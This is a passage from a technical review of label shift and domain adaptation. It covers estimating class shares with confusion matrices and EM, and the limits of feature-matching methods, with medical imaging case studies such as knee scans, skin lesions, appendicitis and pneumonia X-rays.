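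Besides label shift, the method requires that every class at the target also occurs at the source and that C is invertible, so that only one set of weights solves the equations. With two classes, C is invertible unless sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%. The classifier then flags the same fraction of positive and normal scans, so its flags contain no information about the share of positives. With three diseases, if the classifier gives the same mix of answers for two of them, the method can estimate only their combined share. C is also not invertible if the classifier never predicts a rare class. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the predicted probabilities in that case, or merging classes.

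A nearly useless classifier is a problem too, because dividing by a small number magnifies sampling error. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the squared error of the estimated weights is very likely to be below

(A/σ²) × [ ‖w‖² (log n)/n + k (log m)/m ]

for n labelled source cases, m unlabelled target cases and k classes. A is a constant, and σ measures how far C is from not being invertible. The bound grows when the classifier is poor (small σ) or when some class has become much more common (large ‖w‖). Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend collecting training data with equal class shares if nobody knows what the target will look like.

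In 2018 they tested the method by changing the class shares in two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). On MNIST they removed some of the fives from the training data and compared the classifier's outputs on old and new digits. When half the fives were removed, this comparison detected the change more reliably than a leading test that compared the images directly, and training the classifier longer improved detection further. An older way of estimating the weights, which matches the images, became impractical beyond about 8,000 examples. Black box estimation did worse than the older method only on very small datasets, where setting aside half the labelled data for the confusion matrix leaves few examples for training.

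### Expectation-maximisation

A yes-or-no answer discards information, since a scan with a score of 0.99 and one with 0.55 both count as flagged. In 2002 Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a method that uses the scores. It is an application of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for estimating quantities when part of the data, here the labels, is missing:

1. Take the source shares as the first guess for the target.
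2. Correct every target score for the current guess, using the formula for p_target(y|x).
3. Average the corrected scores to get a new guess.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guess stops changing.

Suppose the classifier gives every flagged scan a score of 0.916 and every other scan 0.060, which are the true probabilities of a positive at the source. EM's estimate of the share of positives goes from 37.7% to 14.6%, 9.2%, 7.5% and 6.7%, and settles at 6.0%. The matrix method gives the same answer, as expected with only two possible scores. When scores vary more, EM can use differences between flagged scans that the matrix method ignores.

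Each round of EM increases the likelihood of the target data, which amounts to increasing the average of

log Σ_y w(y) f_y(x)

over the target cases, where f_y(x) is the classifier's score for class y. This function has no lesser peaks at which the search could get stuck. But f_y(x) stands in for the true source probability, so bad scores lead to a bad estimate. If the classifier reported 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.916 and 0.060, its flags would be exactly the same, but EM would settle at 9.7%. Overconfident scores leave EM little to correct, and the result is close to a simple count of the flags.

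EM's theory came much later than the method. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) proved that EM's estimate approaches the true weights as data accumulate if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed from probabilities, is invertible. The class probabilities must be calibrated jointly, because calibrating each class separately is not enough. They split the remaining error into a part that shrinks with more target data and a part due to poor calibration, which more target data cannot reduce.

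In experiments by Garg and colleagues on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and simulated data, EM with calibrated scores had a mean squared error as low as a tenth of the matrix method's. EM lost this advantage when they gave it only the information in the confusion matrix, and its error also rose when they grouped the scores into a few bins. EM's advantage therefore comes from the detail in the scores, and the matrix method is the safer choice when nobody can calibrate them.

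More recent results show the same trade-off. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, compared both methods with a new one that updates its estimate one case at a time. The new method starts from the classes of the most confident predictions, then takes the other cases in order of falling confidence. It corrects each one for the class shares counted so far and adds the most probable label to the count. It then corrects all the cases again. The table gives mean squared errors, in thousandths, for the weights on CIFAR-10 under extreme shifts, with 2,500 labelled images for calibration and for the confusion matrix.

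| Method | Uncalibrated scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the answers | 50.1 | – |
| Confusion matrix (regularised) | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| EM | 14.1 | 3.2 |
| Incremental update | 12.6 | 2.1 |

The calibration in the last column rescales the network's raw outputs by a single factor and adds an adjustment for each class. On MNIST, with a simpler calibration that lacks these adjustments, the incremental method did slightly worse than EM. The incremental method depends on an accurate classifier because it assigns each case entirely to one class. All flagged scans in the knee example have the same score, so the last pass would give them all the same label, and the estimate would be either 10.1% or 0%.

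### How certain is the estimated share?

Suppose the new hospital estimates its share of positives from 617 scans, and the developers measured the example's sensitivity and specificity on 166 positive and 289 normal scans, the same numbers as in the knee study's internal test. The 95% confidence interval for the share then runs from about 2% to 10%. Roughly half of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so more scans from the new hospital could not make the estimate precise.

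With many classes the errors in the confusion matrix interact, and good intervals are harder to compute. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, start from a confidence interval for every entry of C and every entry of μ. They keep all the weights that solve the equations for at least one choice of values within those intervals. These turn out to be exactly the non-negative weights with

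C_high w ≥ μ_low and C_low w ≤ μ_high

where "low" and "high" mark the ends of the intervals. Linear programming, a standard way of optimising under such constraints, then finds the smallest and largest possible value of each weight.

An earlier method solved the equations step by step with intervals in place of numbers. It could use the top of an interval in one step and the bottom of the same interval in the next, although no single matrix can contain both values. In a two-class example, this lowers the limit for one weight only slightly, from 0.118 to 0.111. But the extra width accumulates, and in simulations with 200 or more classes the older intervals were typically almost 2,000 times as long as the new ones. The new intervals are valid for small samples and do not require calibrated scores.

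In *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, Kimura (2025) combines the confusion matrix and the target shares in one Bayesian model, which gives a credible interval for each share. The model assumes that similar classes, such as cars and buses, have similar shares, which steadies the estimates for rare classes. If the assumed similarities are wrong, the estimates are biased, but the bias shrinks as data accumulate.

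Both kinds of interval assume exact label shift. Li and colleagues also tested a case where this assumption probably does not hold, using a classifier of street objects trained in Singapore and applied in Boston. Trailers made up 0.15% of the objects in Singapore and 3.8% in Boston. They used the weights to build prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time. Even with the true Boston shares, the lists included the right label less than 90% of the time, which suggests that objects within a class also looked different in the two cities. Lists that allowed for every weight in the confidence region stayed above 90%, because the region was wide enough to cover some of the error. A larger sample narrows the region and gradually removes this protection.

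### When specificity slips

Suppose now that the new hospital's older scanners produce more artefacts and the example classifier's specificity falls from 95% to 90%. Among 1,000 scans it flags 54 of the 60 positive ones and 94 of the 940 normal ones, or 14.8% in total. The hospital has no labels and still assumes a specificity of 95%, so its estimate is

(0.148 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 11.5%

This is nearly twice the true share, and every percentage point of unnoticed false alarms adds about 1.1 points to the estimate. The error also makes flagged scans seem more reliable than they are. With a share of 11.5% and a specificity of 95%, the hospital would expect 70% of them to show the artery, but only 36% do.

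The knee study's counts show a milder version of this error. The network flagged 53 of the 590 counted external scans, or 9.0%. With the internal sensitivity and specificity, the formula gives a share of 8.2%, but radiologists found the artery in 6.1% of these scans. The correction therefore removes less than a third of the excess from counting flags.

The flags alone cannot reveal the mistake, because any flagged proportion between 5% and 90% exactly matches what some share of positives would produce. Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that uses more of the image, which weights the source cases by the estimated w and tests whether their features now match those at the target. A mismatch beyond sampling error shows that the label shift assumption does not hold. Checking labels is more direct. If a radiologist reread the 148 flagged scans and found only 54 arteries, that would refute the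 expected precision of 70%. Correcting for the share can also go wrong when a network has already learned each hospital's prevalence from traces of its scanner in the images.

### Skin lesions and childhood appendicitis

In the knee study the images changed only a little. Both the images and the shares changed a great deal in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, by Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026). They trained their network on 11,259 images, mostly taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument used by skin specialists, and tested it on 1,376 smartphone photographs from Brazil.

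| Diagnosis | Share of images, source → smartphone | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5.3% → 61.4% | 74% → 96% | 79% → 65% |
| Melanoma | 14.4% → 3.8% | 52% → 21% | 67% → 41% |
| Mole | 69.8% → 17.7% | 93% → 51% | 87% → 76% |
| Benign keratosis | 10.6% → 17.1% | 72% → 46% | 74% → 66% |

All four sensitivities fell, which pure label shift would not have caused. For basal cell carcinoma, F1 rose slightly, from 76.5% to 77.3%, even though the network missed many more cases. The higher share of carcinomas offset the misses: most lesions in the photographs were carcinomas, so the network was nearly always right when it diagnosed one. Because the shares differed so much, a method that made the two sets of representations look alike as a whole would have to match many moles with carcinomas.

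Shakir and colleagues estimated how much of the loss was due to the change in class shares. The average F1 over the four classes fell by 19.4 points, from 74.3% to 54.9%. They then drew 52 images per class from each collection 10,000 times and recalculated the scores without retraining the network. The gap narrowed to 14.8 points, so the shares account for roughly a quarter of the loss. Balanced accuracy, the average of the four sensitivities, fell by a similar 14.6 points without resampling.

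The cameras may not explain all of the remaining three-quarters of the loss. "Benign keratosis" covers a wider group of lesions in the largest training collection than in the smartphone collection, so part of the loss may be due to concept shift.

Referral habits can change both the share of positives and the kind of patients. Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity of pediatric appendicitis*, trained models on 430 children with suspected appendicitis at a children's hospital in Regensburg, Germany, and tested them on 301 children at a general hospital in Düsseldorf. Appendicitis was present in 57.2% of the Regensburg children and 76.2% of the Düsseldorf children. Family doctors in Düsseldorf tended to refer children once the diagnosis was fairly clear, while the Regensburg hospital also admitted unclear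 cases for observation. The hospitals also recorded different things, and among children with an entry for whether the appendix was visible on ultrasound, it was described as visible in 64.5% in Regensburg and 24.3% in Düsseldorf.

The best model's AUC for diagnosing appendicitis fell from 0.96 to 0.85. Sensitivity and specificity at the original cut-off of 0.50 also worsened, which Marcinkevičs and colleagues suggest may be related to the change in prevalence. A change in prevalence alone would not lower these measures, so the children within each class or their records must also have differed.

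The models also predicted whether a child would have surgery, a label that probably meant different things at the two hospitals. Regensburg operated on 38.4% of the children, far fewer than had appendicitis, while Düsseldorf operated on 80.5%, slightly more than had it. The hospitals seem to have had different policies on when to operate, and correcting for class shares cannot fix that difference.

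Retraining on all the Regensburg children and 80% of the Düsseldorf children helped little. The best model's AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.87 for diagnosis and fell from 0.85 to 0.83 for surgery. Only about 60 children remained for testing, so neither difference means much.

### Cut-offs and measures

Marcinkevičs and colleagues recommend recalibrating both the model and its cut-off at a new hospital. Where the cut-off should be depends on what mistakes cost. If a missed artery costs M and a false alarm costs F, flagging a scan with probability p of showing the artery is worthwhile when pM > (1 − p)F, or

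p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 0.10 at any hospital, provided that p is corrected for the local share of positives. For the example classifier's uncorrected scores, the equivalent cut-off is 0.10 at the training share and 0.51 at the new hospital. A cut-off chosen to maximise F1, as in the knee study, does not reflect a fixed trade-off between misses and false alarms, because F1 depends on the share of positives. In the example, F1 falls from 0.91 to 0.67 while sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

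Correcting the scores but leaving the cut-off at 0.50 makes a classifier less likely to predict rare classes. The scan whose score fell from 0.80 to 0.30 would no longer be flagged, even if it showed the artery. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10, where correcting the scores under extreme shifts slightly raised accuracy but considerably lowered the average sensitivity across classes. A clinic looking for a rare condition would usually prefer higher sensitivity, even if accuracy fell slightly.

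Measures that depend on the share of positives can also make a worse classifier look better. For predicting surgery, the best appendicitis model's AUC fell from 0.94 in Regensburg to 0.85 in Düsseldorf, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity, rose from 0.92 to 0.96. Random guessing would give an area equal to the share of positives, which was 0.38 in Regensburg and 0.81 in Düsseldorf, so the model's advantage over guessing fell from 0.54 to 0.15.

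Precision still matters to the people who check the flagged cases, but they need it calculated for the share of positives among their own patients. With the sensitivity and specificity from the external test, the knee network's precision is 66% where 6% of patients have the artery, about 23% where 1% have it, and 11% where 0.4% have it, which is the lowest published estimate of its prevalence.

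## Matching features across sites when class shares differ

Correcting a classifier's scores for new class shares does not correct for differences in how the images look. Class shares and image appearance both changed between the dermatoscope and smartphone photographs. In such cases, developers often turn to domain adaptation, as the cochlear-implant team did. The usual methods compare each site's cases as a whole and make the two sites' representations alike. But if one site has far more positive cases than the other, accurate representations should differ between the sites, and removing that difference creates errors.

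### Three ways to match representations

Adversarial training adds a second classifier, the discriminator, which learns to identify the site from the representation. The encoder learns to help the final layer predict source labels and, at the same time, to make the discriminator fail. The combined loss is

L = L_label − λ L_site

where L_label is the average loss on the source's labels, L_site is the discriminator's loss on cases from both sites, and λ sets the strength of the matching. The encoder and final layer adjust to reduce L, while the discriminator adjusts to reduce L_site. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes a way to do both at once with a "gradient reversal layer" between encoder and discriminator. This layer passes representations forward unchanged but multiplies the corrections that flow back to the encoder by −1, so a change that would have helped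 the discriminator becomes one that hinders it. With equal numbers of cases from each site, a discriminator reduced to guessing has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, needs no discriminator. It compares the two sites' covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. For d features the loss is

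L_CORAL = (1/4d²) Σᵢⱼ [Cov_source(i, j) − Cov_target(i, j)]²

Class shares affect the feature covariances that CORAL matches. If a feature equals 1 for every positive case and 0 for every negative one, its variance is q(1 − q), where q is the share of positives. That is 0.25 at a site where half the cases are positive and 0.09 at a site where a tenth are. CORAL would penalise this difference even though the feature separates the classes perfectly at both sites. But it is a looser constraint than adversarial matching, because an encoder could also equalise the variances by stretching the feature's values at the target site.

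Maximum classifier discrepancy trains two final layers on one encoder. Both layers first learn the source's labels. Developers then alternate between adjusting the layers to disagree as much as possible about target cases while staying accurate on source cases, and adjusting the encoder to reduce that disagreement. The discrepancy loss is the average absolute difference between the two predicted probabilities for the same target case. Two classifiers that agree on the source can disagree only where source data are sparse. Adjusting the encoder therefore moves target cases towards regions where the source's labels determine the prediction, but not necessarily towards the right class.

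### Why a perfect match costs accuracy

Suppose the matching succeeds completely, so that representations have the same distribution at both sites. The final layer's answer depends only on the representation, so it calls the same fraction f of cases positive in both places. Let q_S and q_T be the true shares of positives at source and target, and let e_S and e_T be the error rates. At either site, f differs from the true share by

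f − q = false positives − missed positives

with both counted as fractions of all cases. The error rate is the sum of these two fractions, so it can't be smaller than the size of their difference. That gives e_S ≥ |f − q_S| and e_T ≥ |f − q_T|, and therefore

e_S + e_T ≥ |f − q_S| + |f − q_T| ≥ |q_S − q_T|

If 50% of patients are positive at the source site and 10% at the target, and the features are matched exactly, a classifier's error rates at the two sites add up to at least 40 percentage points. A classifier that is perfect at the source will also call half the target's patients positive. Only 10 in 100 of them are, so at least 40 in 100 are false alarms. If only the class shares differed between sites (pure label shift), an unadapted classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity would have error rates adding up to only 20 points.

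Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, prove that if class shares differ and the feature distributions match exactly, a classifier with zero source error must make errors on the target. In their example, half the source images and a quarter of the target images show dogs, and the rest show cats. With matched features, a classifier that is perfect at the source labels half the target images as dogs, so it gets at most 75% of the target right.

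In the knee-scan study, one class made up 36.5% of the internal test set and 6.0% of the external one. If the representations matched perfectly, the error rates on the two sets would add up to at least 30.5 points, compared with 4.7 for the unadapted network. With more than two classes, this minimum is half the sum of the absolute differences in share, which is about 63 points for the skin lesions.

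An imperfect match forces less error. The total variation distance d between the two distributions of representations is the largest difference between the sites in the probability of any set of representations. The fractions classified as positive at the two sites can differ by up to d, so the limit falls to |q_S − q_T| − d. In the example, a classifier can be error-free at both sites only if d is at least 40 points. When d is 40 points, the best possible discriminator would identify the site correctly 70% of the time.

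### The bound of Zhao and colleagues

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a similar limit with a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Their bound is

e_S + e_T ≥ ½ [d_JS(labels) − d_JS(representations)]²

where each distance is between source and target. The proof goes from the true share at the source to the fraction called positive there, then to the fraction called positive at the target, and finally to the true share at the target. The distance covered by the middle step is at most d_JS(representations), and each of the other two is at most the square root of that site's error rate.

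The theorem applies when there are two classes, each input has one correct label at its site, the prediction depends on the input only through the representation, and the label distributions are at least as far apart as the representations. It requires neither covariate shift nor label shift, and it still holds if each site has its own encoder. For shares of 50% and 10% and a perfect match, it gives a limit of only about 7 points, which is much weaker than the simple counting argument.

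Both limits apply to the sum of the source and target errors. A matched classifier could be perfect at the target and misclassify 40% of source cases, which might suit a target hospital that only cares about its own patients. But training tends to reduce the source error and leave the error at the target, because all the labels come from the source.

Matching features can fail even when class shares are equal. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" makes no errors at either site. An encoder that adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs makes the two sets match perfectly, with both spread evenly between 0 and 1. However, the upper half is now positive at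 the source and the lower half at the target. Any answer a classifier gives for an encoded value is right at one site and wrong at the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%. The theorem's lower limit on that sum is zero here, because half the cases at each site are positive.

### One shift at a time

Real sites rarely differ only in class shares, but a simulation can change class shares alone. In *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, Kharuk (2026) simulated a grid of nine detectors that record showers of particles set off by cosmic rays. A small network estimates each shower's energy on a scale from 0 to 1. Because energy is a number rather than a class, its distribution takes the place of class shares. Kharuk could change the shape of the recorded pulses, the way the signal weakens with distance, or the distribution of energies.

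The table gives the distance between the predicted and true distributions of energy at the target. The best achievable value is about 0.003.

| What differs between source and target | No adaptation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse shape | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Weakening with distance | 0.143 | 0.014 |
| Energies only (label shift) | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Weakening with distance and energies | 0.143 | 0.14 |

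Adversarial training removed most of the error when only the signals differed. Under pure label shift, the network needed no correction, and matching pulled its predictions towards the source's energies. With stronger matching, training collapsed and the predictions became unrelated to the true values. When both the signals and the labels shifted, the adapted network was about as wrong as the unadapted one, but in the opposite direction.

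The discriminator's loss did not show whether adaptation had worked, because it settled at ln 2, the value for random guessing, in both cases. Representations can still differ between sites when the discriminator is guessing. In the distance experiment, Kharuk trained a new classifier to identify the site from the finished representations. It was right 83% of the time without adaptation and 94% of the time after successful adaptation. The adapted network needed information about the signal's spread to estimate the energy, and this information also identified the site. Adversarial training can therefore work well partly because it does not achieve its aim of making the representations match.

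Kharuk suggests comparing reconstruction errors at the two sites before adapting a classifier, using a network trained to compress and reconstruct source events. The target's error was the same as the source's under pure label shift but about 20 times as large when the pulses or the spread of the signal changed. Hospital images would probably give a less clear-cut result, since images of rare kinds of patient can also be hard to reconstruct.

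### Thirteen methods under changing class shares

In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested domain adaptation on 14 collections of images, text and tabular records. They kept each source's class shares fixed and resampled the target to change its shares by anywhere from nothing to a severe amount. Under their formula, if two classes start out equally common, the most severe setting leaves one of them below 10% of the target in about six draws out of ten. Inputs within each class could also differ between source and target. The team trained more than 30,000 models on the resulting 560 pairs of source and target.

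The 13 methods included adversarial training, maximum classifier discrepancy, CORAL and several kinds of pseudo-labelling. The team chose settings and stopping points from source data only, as a hospital without target labels would have to. The methods often beat an unadapted classifier when class shares changed little. When shares changed severely, the popular methods often did worse than the unadapted classifier on images, except Noisy Student, a pseudo-labelling method. Earlier work had already shown this problem in adversarial training, and the team found it in other methods too.

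Garg and colleagues then added two corrections that work with almost any method. The first resamples the data before each round of training so that all classes are equally common in the source and all pseudo-labels are equally common in the target. The second, applied after training, estimates the target's real class shares from the classifier's answers, as in the knee example, and uses them to reweight the classifier's probabilities. The corrections often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy when class shares changed a lot, and changed accuracy by less than half a point when shares stayed the same.

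The next table averages over mild and severe changes, so the gains look smaller. Each cell gives accuracy before and after correction. In conditional adversarial training, the discriminator also receives the classifier's predictions. BN-adapt recalculates the averages and spreads that a network uses to standardise its features, and FixMatch trains on confident pseudo-labels. The unadapted classifier received only the reweighting.

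| Method | All 11 image collections | Tumour patches (Camelyon17) | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 68.9% → 69.0% | 77.0% → 77.9% | 69.0% → 70.3% |
| Adversarial (DANN) | 70.9% → 71.8% | 86.7% → 88.8% | 60.1% → 54.5% |
| Conditional adversarial | 71.4% → 72.3% | 85.5% → 88.5% | 60.8% → 55.2% |
| BN-adapt | 69.7% → 70.9% | 85.7% → 89.3% | 65.5% → 65.6% |
| FixMatch | 73.4% → 74.1% | 86.3% → 86.8% | 68.4% → 66.7% |

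Matching helped a great deal on the tumour patches, where hospitals differ mainly in colour, and the corrections helped further. On the satellite images, every method did worse than no adaptation, and correcting the adversarial ones made them worse still. Resampling caused this further drop, since reweighting alone raised DANN from 60.1% to 61.6%. Wrong pseudo-labels may be part of the reason, but low accuracy alone does not explain it, because resampling still helped slightly on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings and drawings, where accuracy was lower.

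Reweighting probably raises overall accuracy partly by lowering accuracy on rare classes, as with the corrected scores on CIFAR-10. Using target labels to choose when to stop training changed the team's accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 points on tabular data. A hospital without labels therefore could not count on the accuracy reported in papers where training stops at the best target result.

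The networks in RLSbench, such as ResNet-50 for images and DistilBERT for text, are small by current standards. Matching may help large pretrained encoders less because they can already do well without it. Frozen pathology encoders, for example, reached about 97% at Camelyon17's test hospital without any adaptation. The counting argument applies to encoders of every size, so perfectly matching a large encoder's outputs would still lose 40 points in the example.

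### Weighting the classes before matching

If the target has fewer positives, developers can give the source's positives less weight before comparing the sites. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, base this on an assumption they call generalised label shift. Write z for the representation. The assumption is that

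p_source(z|y) = p_target(z|y) for every class y

Ordinary label shift requires this of the images themselves, whereas here it only has to hold after the encoder has removed differences such as colour. It follows that

p_target(z) = Σ_y w(y) p_source(z, y)

where w(y) is again the ratio of target share to source share. With 50% positives at the source and 10% at the target, positives get a weight of 0.2 and negatives 1.8. The weighted source then has 10% positives as well, so matching it to the target no longer forces any errors.

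If the assumption holds, the source and target error rates, e_S and e_T, add up to at most twice the error rate of the source's worst-classified class. For a classifier that misses 5% of positives and wrongly flags 3% of negatives at the source, the sum would be at most 10 percentage points, whatever the target's class shares.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues find the weights by solving the confusion-matrix equations after every round of training and moving halfway from the old weights to the new ones. They tested the method on collections where they had removed 70% of the source cases in half of the classes.

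| Collection | No adaptation | Adversarial | Weighted, estimated shares | Weighted, true shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| Synthetic to real objects (Visda) | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office and household objects (Office-Home) | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

Zhao and colleagues found that target accuracy under adversarial training rose quickly and then declined while source accuracy kept improving. This fits their bound, but ordinary overtraining could produce the same pattern. When Tachet des Combes and colleagues later trained on the digits, target accuracy declined again with plain adversarial training but kept improving with the weighted version, so the mismatch in class shares is the likelier cause.

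The gains in the table are probably larger than a user would get, because the team reported each run's best test accuracy. In RLSbench, which did not use target labels to stop training, weighting made almost no difference on average. Adversarial training scored 70.9% without the weights and 70.8% with them, and the conditional version scored 71.4% without them and 71.5% with them. The benchmark's resampling and reweighting helped more.

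Estimating the weights during matching can leave them stuck at the wrong values. The method starts with all weights equal to 1. If the encoder matched the sites perfectly before the weights changed, a classifier with no errors on a balanced source would label half the target positive. The equations would then return weights of 1 even if the class shares differed. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that when the source error is zero and the match is perfect, the estimate equals whatever weights the matching used. They present this as evidence of stability but acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that the weights are correct.

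Wu and colleagues avoid estimating the shares. They allow each region of the representation to be more common at the target than at the source, up to a chosen factor, and penalise only the excess. In the running example, a factor of 1.8 is enough to permit a perfect classifier, because negatives rise from 50% of cases at the source to 90% at the target. A larger factor allows for a larger change in shares but constrains the encoder less. Wu and colleagues warn that their method, like the other adversarial methods, may match the wrong classes.

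Weighting also fails if the sites use different lists of labels. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) examined a case in which the target's annotation standard had no way to record one of the source's classes. The procedures it tested for estimating class shares and detecting the mismatch did not identify the missing class, so the correction had to be based on the target's documentation.

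### Static representations and the cochlear-implant results

Wang, Young and Wong blamed the failure of domain adaptation on static representations that cannot adjust, particularly under label shift. A change in class shares cannot be the main cause, because the median split left the shares almost equal. They differed from Chicago's by less than one percentage point in Melbourne and by about three in Hong Kong. The counting argument therefore allows error rates that add up to three points or less, but after matching they added up to 72 points for Chicago and Melbourne and to about 60 for each of the other two pairs. (By chance, the Hong Kong children used for matching may have been less evenly split, since there were only 13 or 14 of them.)

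A static representation works best under pure label shift, since only the probabilities and the cut-off need updating. Kharuk's unadapted network was as accurate as possible under this shift, and matching made it worse. On a collection of online comments in RLSbench, Garg and colleagues raised the unadapted classifier's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.1% by re-estimating the class shares, and no adaptation method with both corrections did better. The complaint about static representations is fair when developers match them across sites with different class shares, which did not happen here.

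The use of different language tests, which Wang, Young and Wong call label shift, remains a strong candidate explanation. Zhao and colleagues show that the target error is at most the sum of the source error, a measure of how far apart the two sites' inputs are, and the average disagreement between their labelling rules. Matching can reduce the distance between inputs, but not the disagreement between Melbourne's and Chicago's tests. If 30% of Melbourne's children would change groups under Chicago's test, a classifier that copied Chicago's rule perfectly would still misclassify those children.

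The matching may also have paired the wrong classes. With equal class shares, matching Chicago's high improvers with Melbourne's low improvers satisfies the objective just as well as the correct pairing. A partial swap could explain Melbourne's below-chance accuracy of 43.81%, but so could bad luck, because the test group had only about 16 children. Seven correct out of 16 gives a 95% interval from 23% to 67%.

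Small samples could also have made the matching unreliable. A representation with 1,000 features has about 500,000 distinct variances and covariances, and CORAL would have to estimate them from 13 or 14 children in Hong Kong, so much of what it matched would be noise. The discrepancy loss may have added to the problem because, as printed, it compares one classifier's output for a source scan with the other's output for a target scan. Those scans show different children, so reducing the difference would push all predictions towards the same value. The printed formula may just contain a notation error.

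The team could distinguish between some of these explanations with data it already has. It could freeze the matched representation, train a new final layer on some of Melbourne's labels and test it on other Melbourne children. High accuracy would show that the representation was adequate and that the relation between features and labels had changed, either because the tests differ or because the matching had swapped the classes. If accuracy stayed near 50%, either the representation would contain little usable information about Melbourne's outcomes or the sample would be too small to extract it.

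The directed evolution model's better results don't settle the question either. Each round of that method still includes the adversarial, CORAL and discrepancy losses, so comparing it with ordinary domain adaptation doesn't test what happens without feature matching.

### Updating with the classifier's own answers

BN-adapt is the simplest update and needs no pseudo-labels. Many image networks standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, and BN-adapt recalculates both at the target site. This removes an overall change in brightness, but it also makes the standardised values depend on the site's class shares. Suppose a feature is about 1 for diseased leaves and 0 for healthy ones, and the network classifies a leaf as diseased if its standardised value is above zero. When half the leaves are diseased, the average and the standard deviation are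 both 0.5, so a healthy leaf with an unusually high value of 0.2 becomes −0.6 and is classified correctly. When a tenth are diseased, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the same leaf becomes +0.33 and is classified as diseased.

*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) found that recalculating the statistics failed to help across three collections of leaf photographs, and did more harm where class shares differed more (a rank correlation of 0.62). The correlation is suggestive at best, because three collections allow only six combinations of source and target, and collections with different shares may also differ in other ways. On the tumour patches in RLSbench, the same update raised accuracy from 77.0% to 85.7%, and to 89.3% with both corrections. The update seems to help when the appearance of the images has changed a lot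 and developers also account for the difference in class shares.

Pseudo-labels add information about classes, but they also include the classifier's mistakes. If 10 of 100 target patients are positive, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity labels 18 patients positive, and nine of those labels are wrong. Developers who train a network on these uncorrected labels give it almost twice the true share of positives. Correcting the scores for the estimated share before assigning labels would remove some of the false positives but miss more of the real ones.

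Resampling these patients so that both pseudo-labels are equally common helps matching but makes the training labels less accurate. It raises the true share of positives from 10% to about 26%, which puts a balanced source 24 points away instead of 40 and lowers the minimum error that a perfect match causes. But it also raises the proportion of wrong pseudo-labels from 10% to about 26%, because the unreliable positive labels now make up half the data. If each new classifier is better than the last, the resampled shares move closer to balance and the labels improve with each round, but if it reproduces the errors, repeating the process only makes it more confident in them.

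It is hard to tell which of these is happening without target labels. Kharuk proposes training each version several times from different random starting points and choosing the settings for which the runs agree best. In the simulations, this always gave an error within 25% of the best available. But agreement shows only that the result is stable, and several runs can reach the same wrong matching.

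Labelling even a modest number of target cases would give a more direct check. On the satellite images, corrected adversarial training was 14.5 points less accurate than no adaptation. Comparing the two classifiers on the same 100 labelled cases would probably have revealed a loss that large.

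## Tuberculosis coughs and pneumonia X-rays: when the site gives away the label

When hospitals have different shares of positive cases, unlike in Camelyon17, knowing the hospital helps predict the label. A network can learn to recognize a hospital's scanner or microphone and raise or lower its scores to match the disease rate there. The scanner or microphone is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the patient's condition.

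### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration of this problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained models on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital, and kept a smaller collection from Indiana University's network for testing. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, so its patients were sicker. Its labels were also looser, because the software that read radiologists' reports counted pneumonia even when a report mentioned it only as a possibility.

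The table gives AUCs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Trained on | New images from the training hospitals | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 (0.721–0.778) | 0.695 (0.683–0.706) | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 (0.793–0.812) | 0.717 (0.687–0.746) | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) |
| Both | 0.931 (0.927–0.936) | – | 0.815 (0.745–0.885) |

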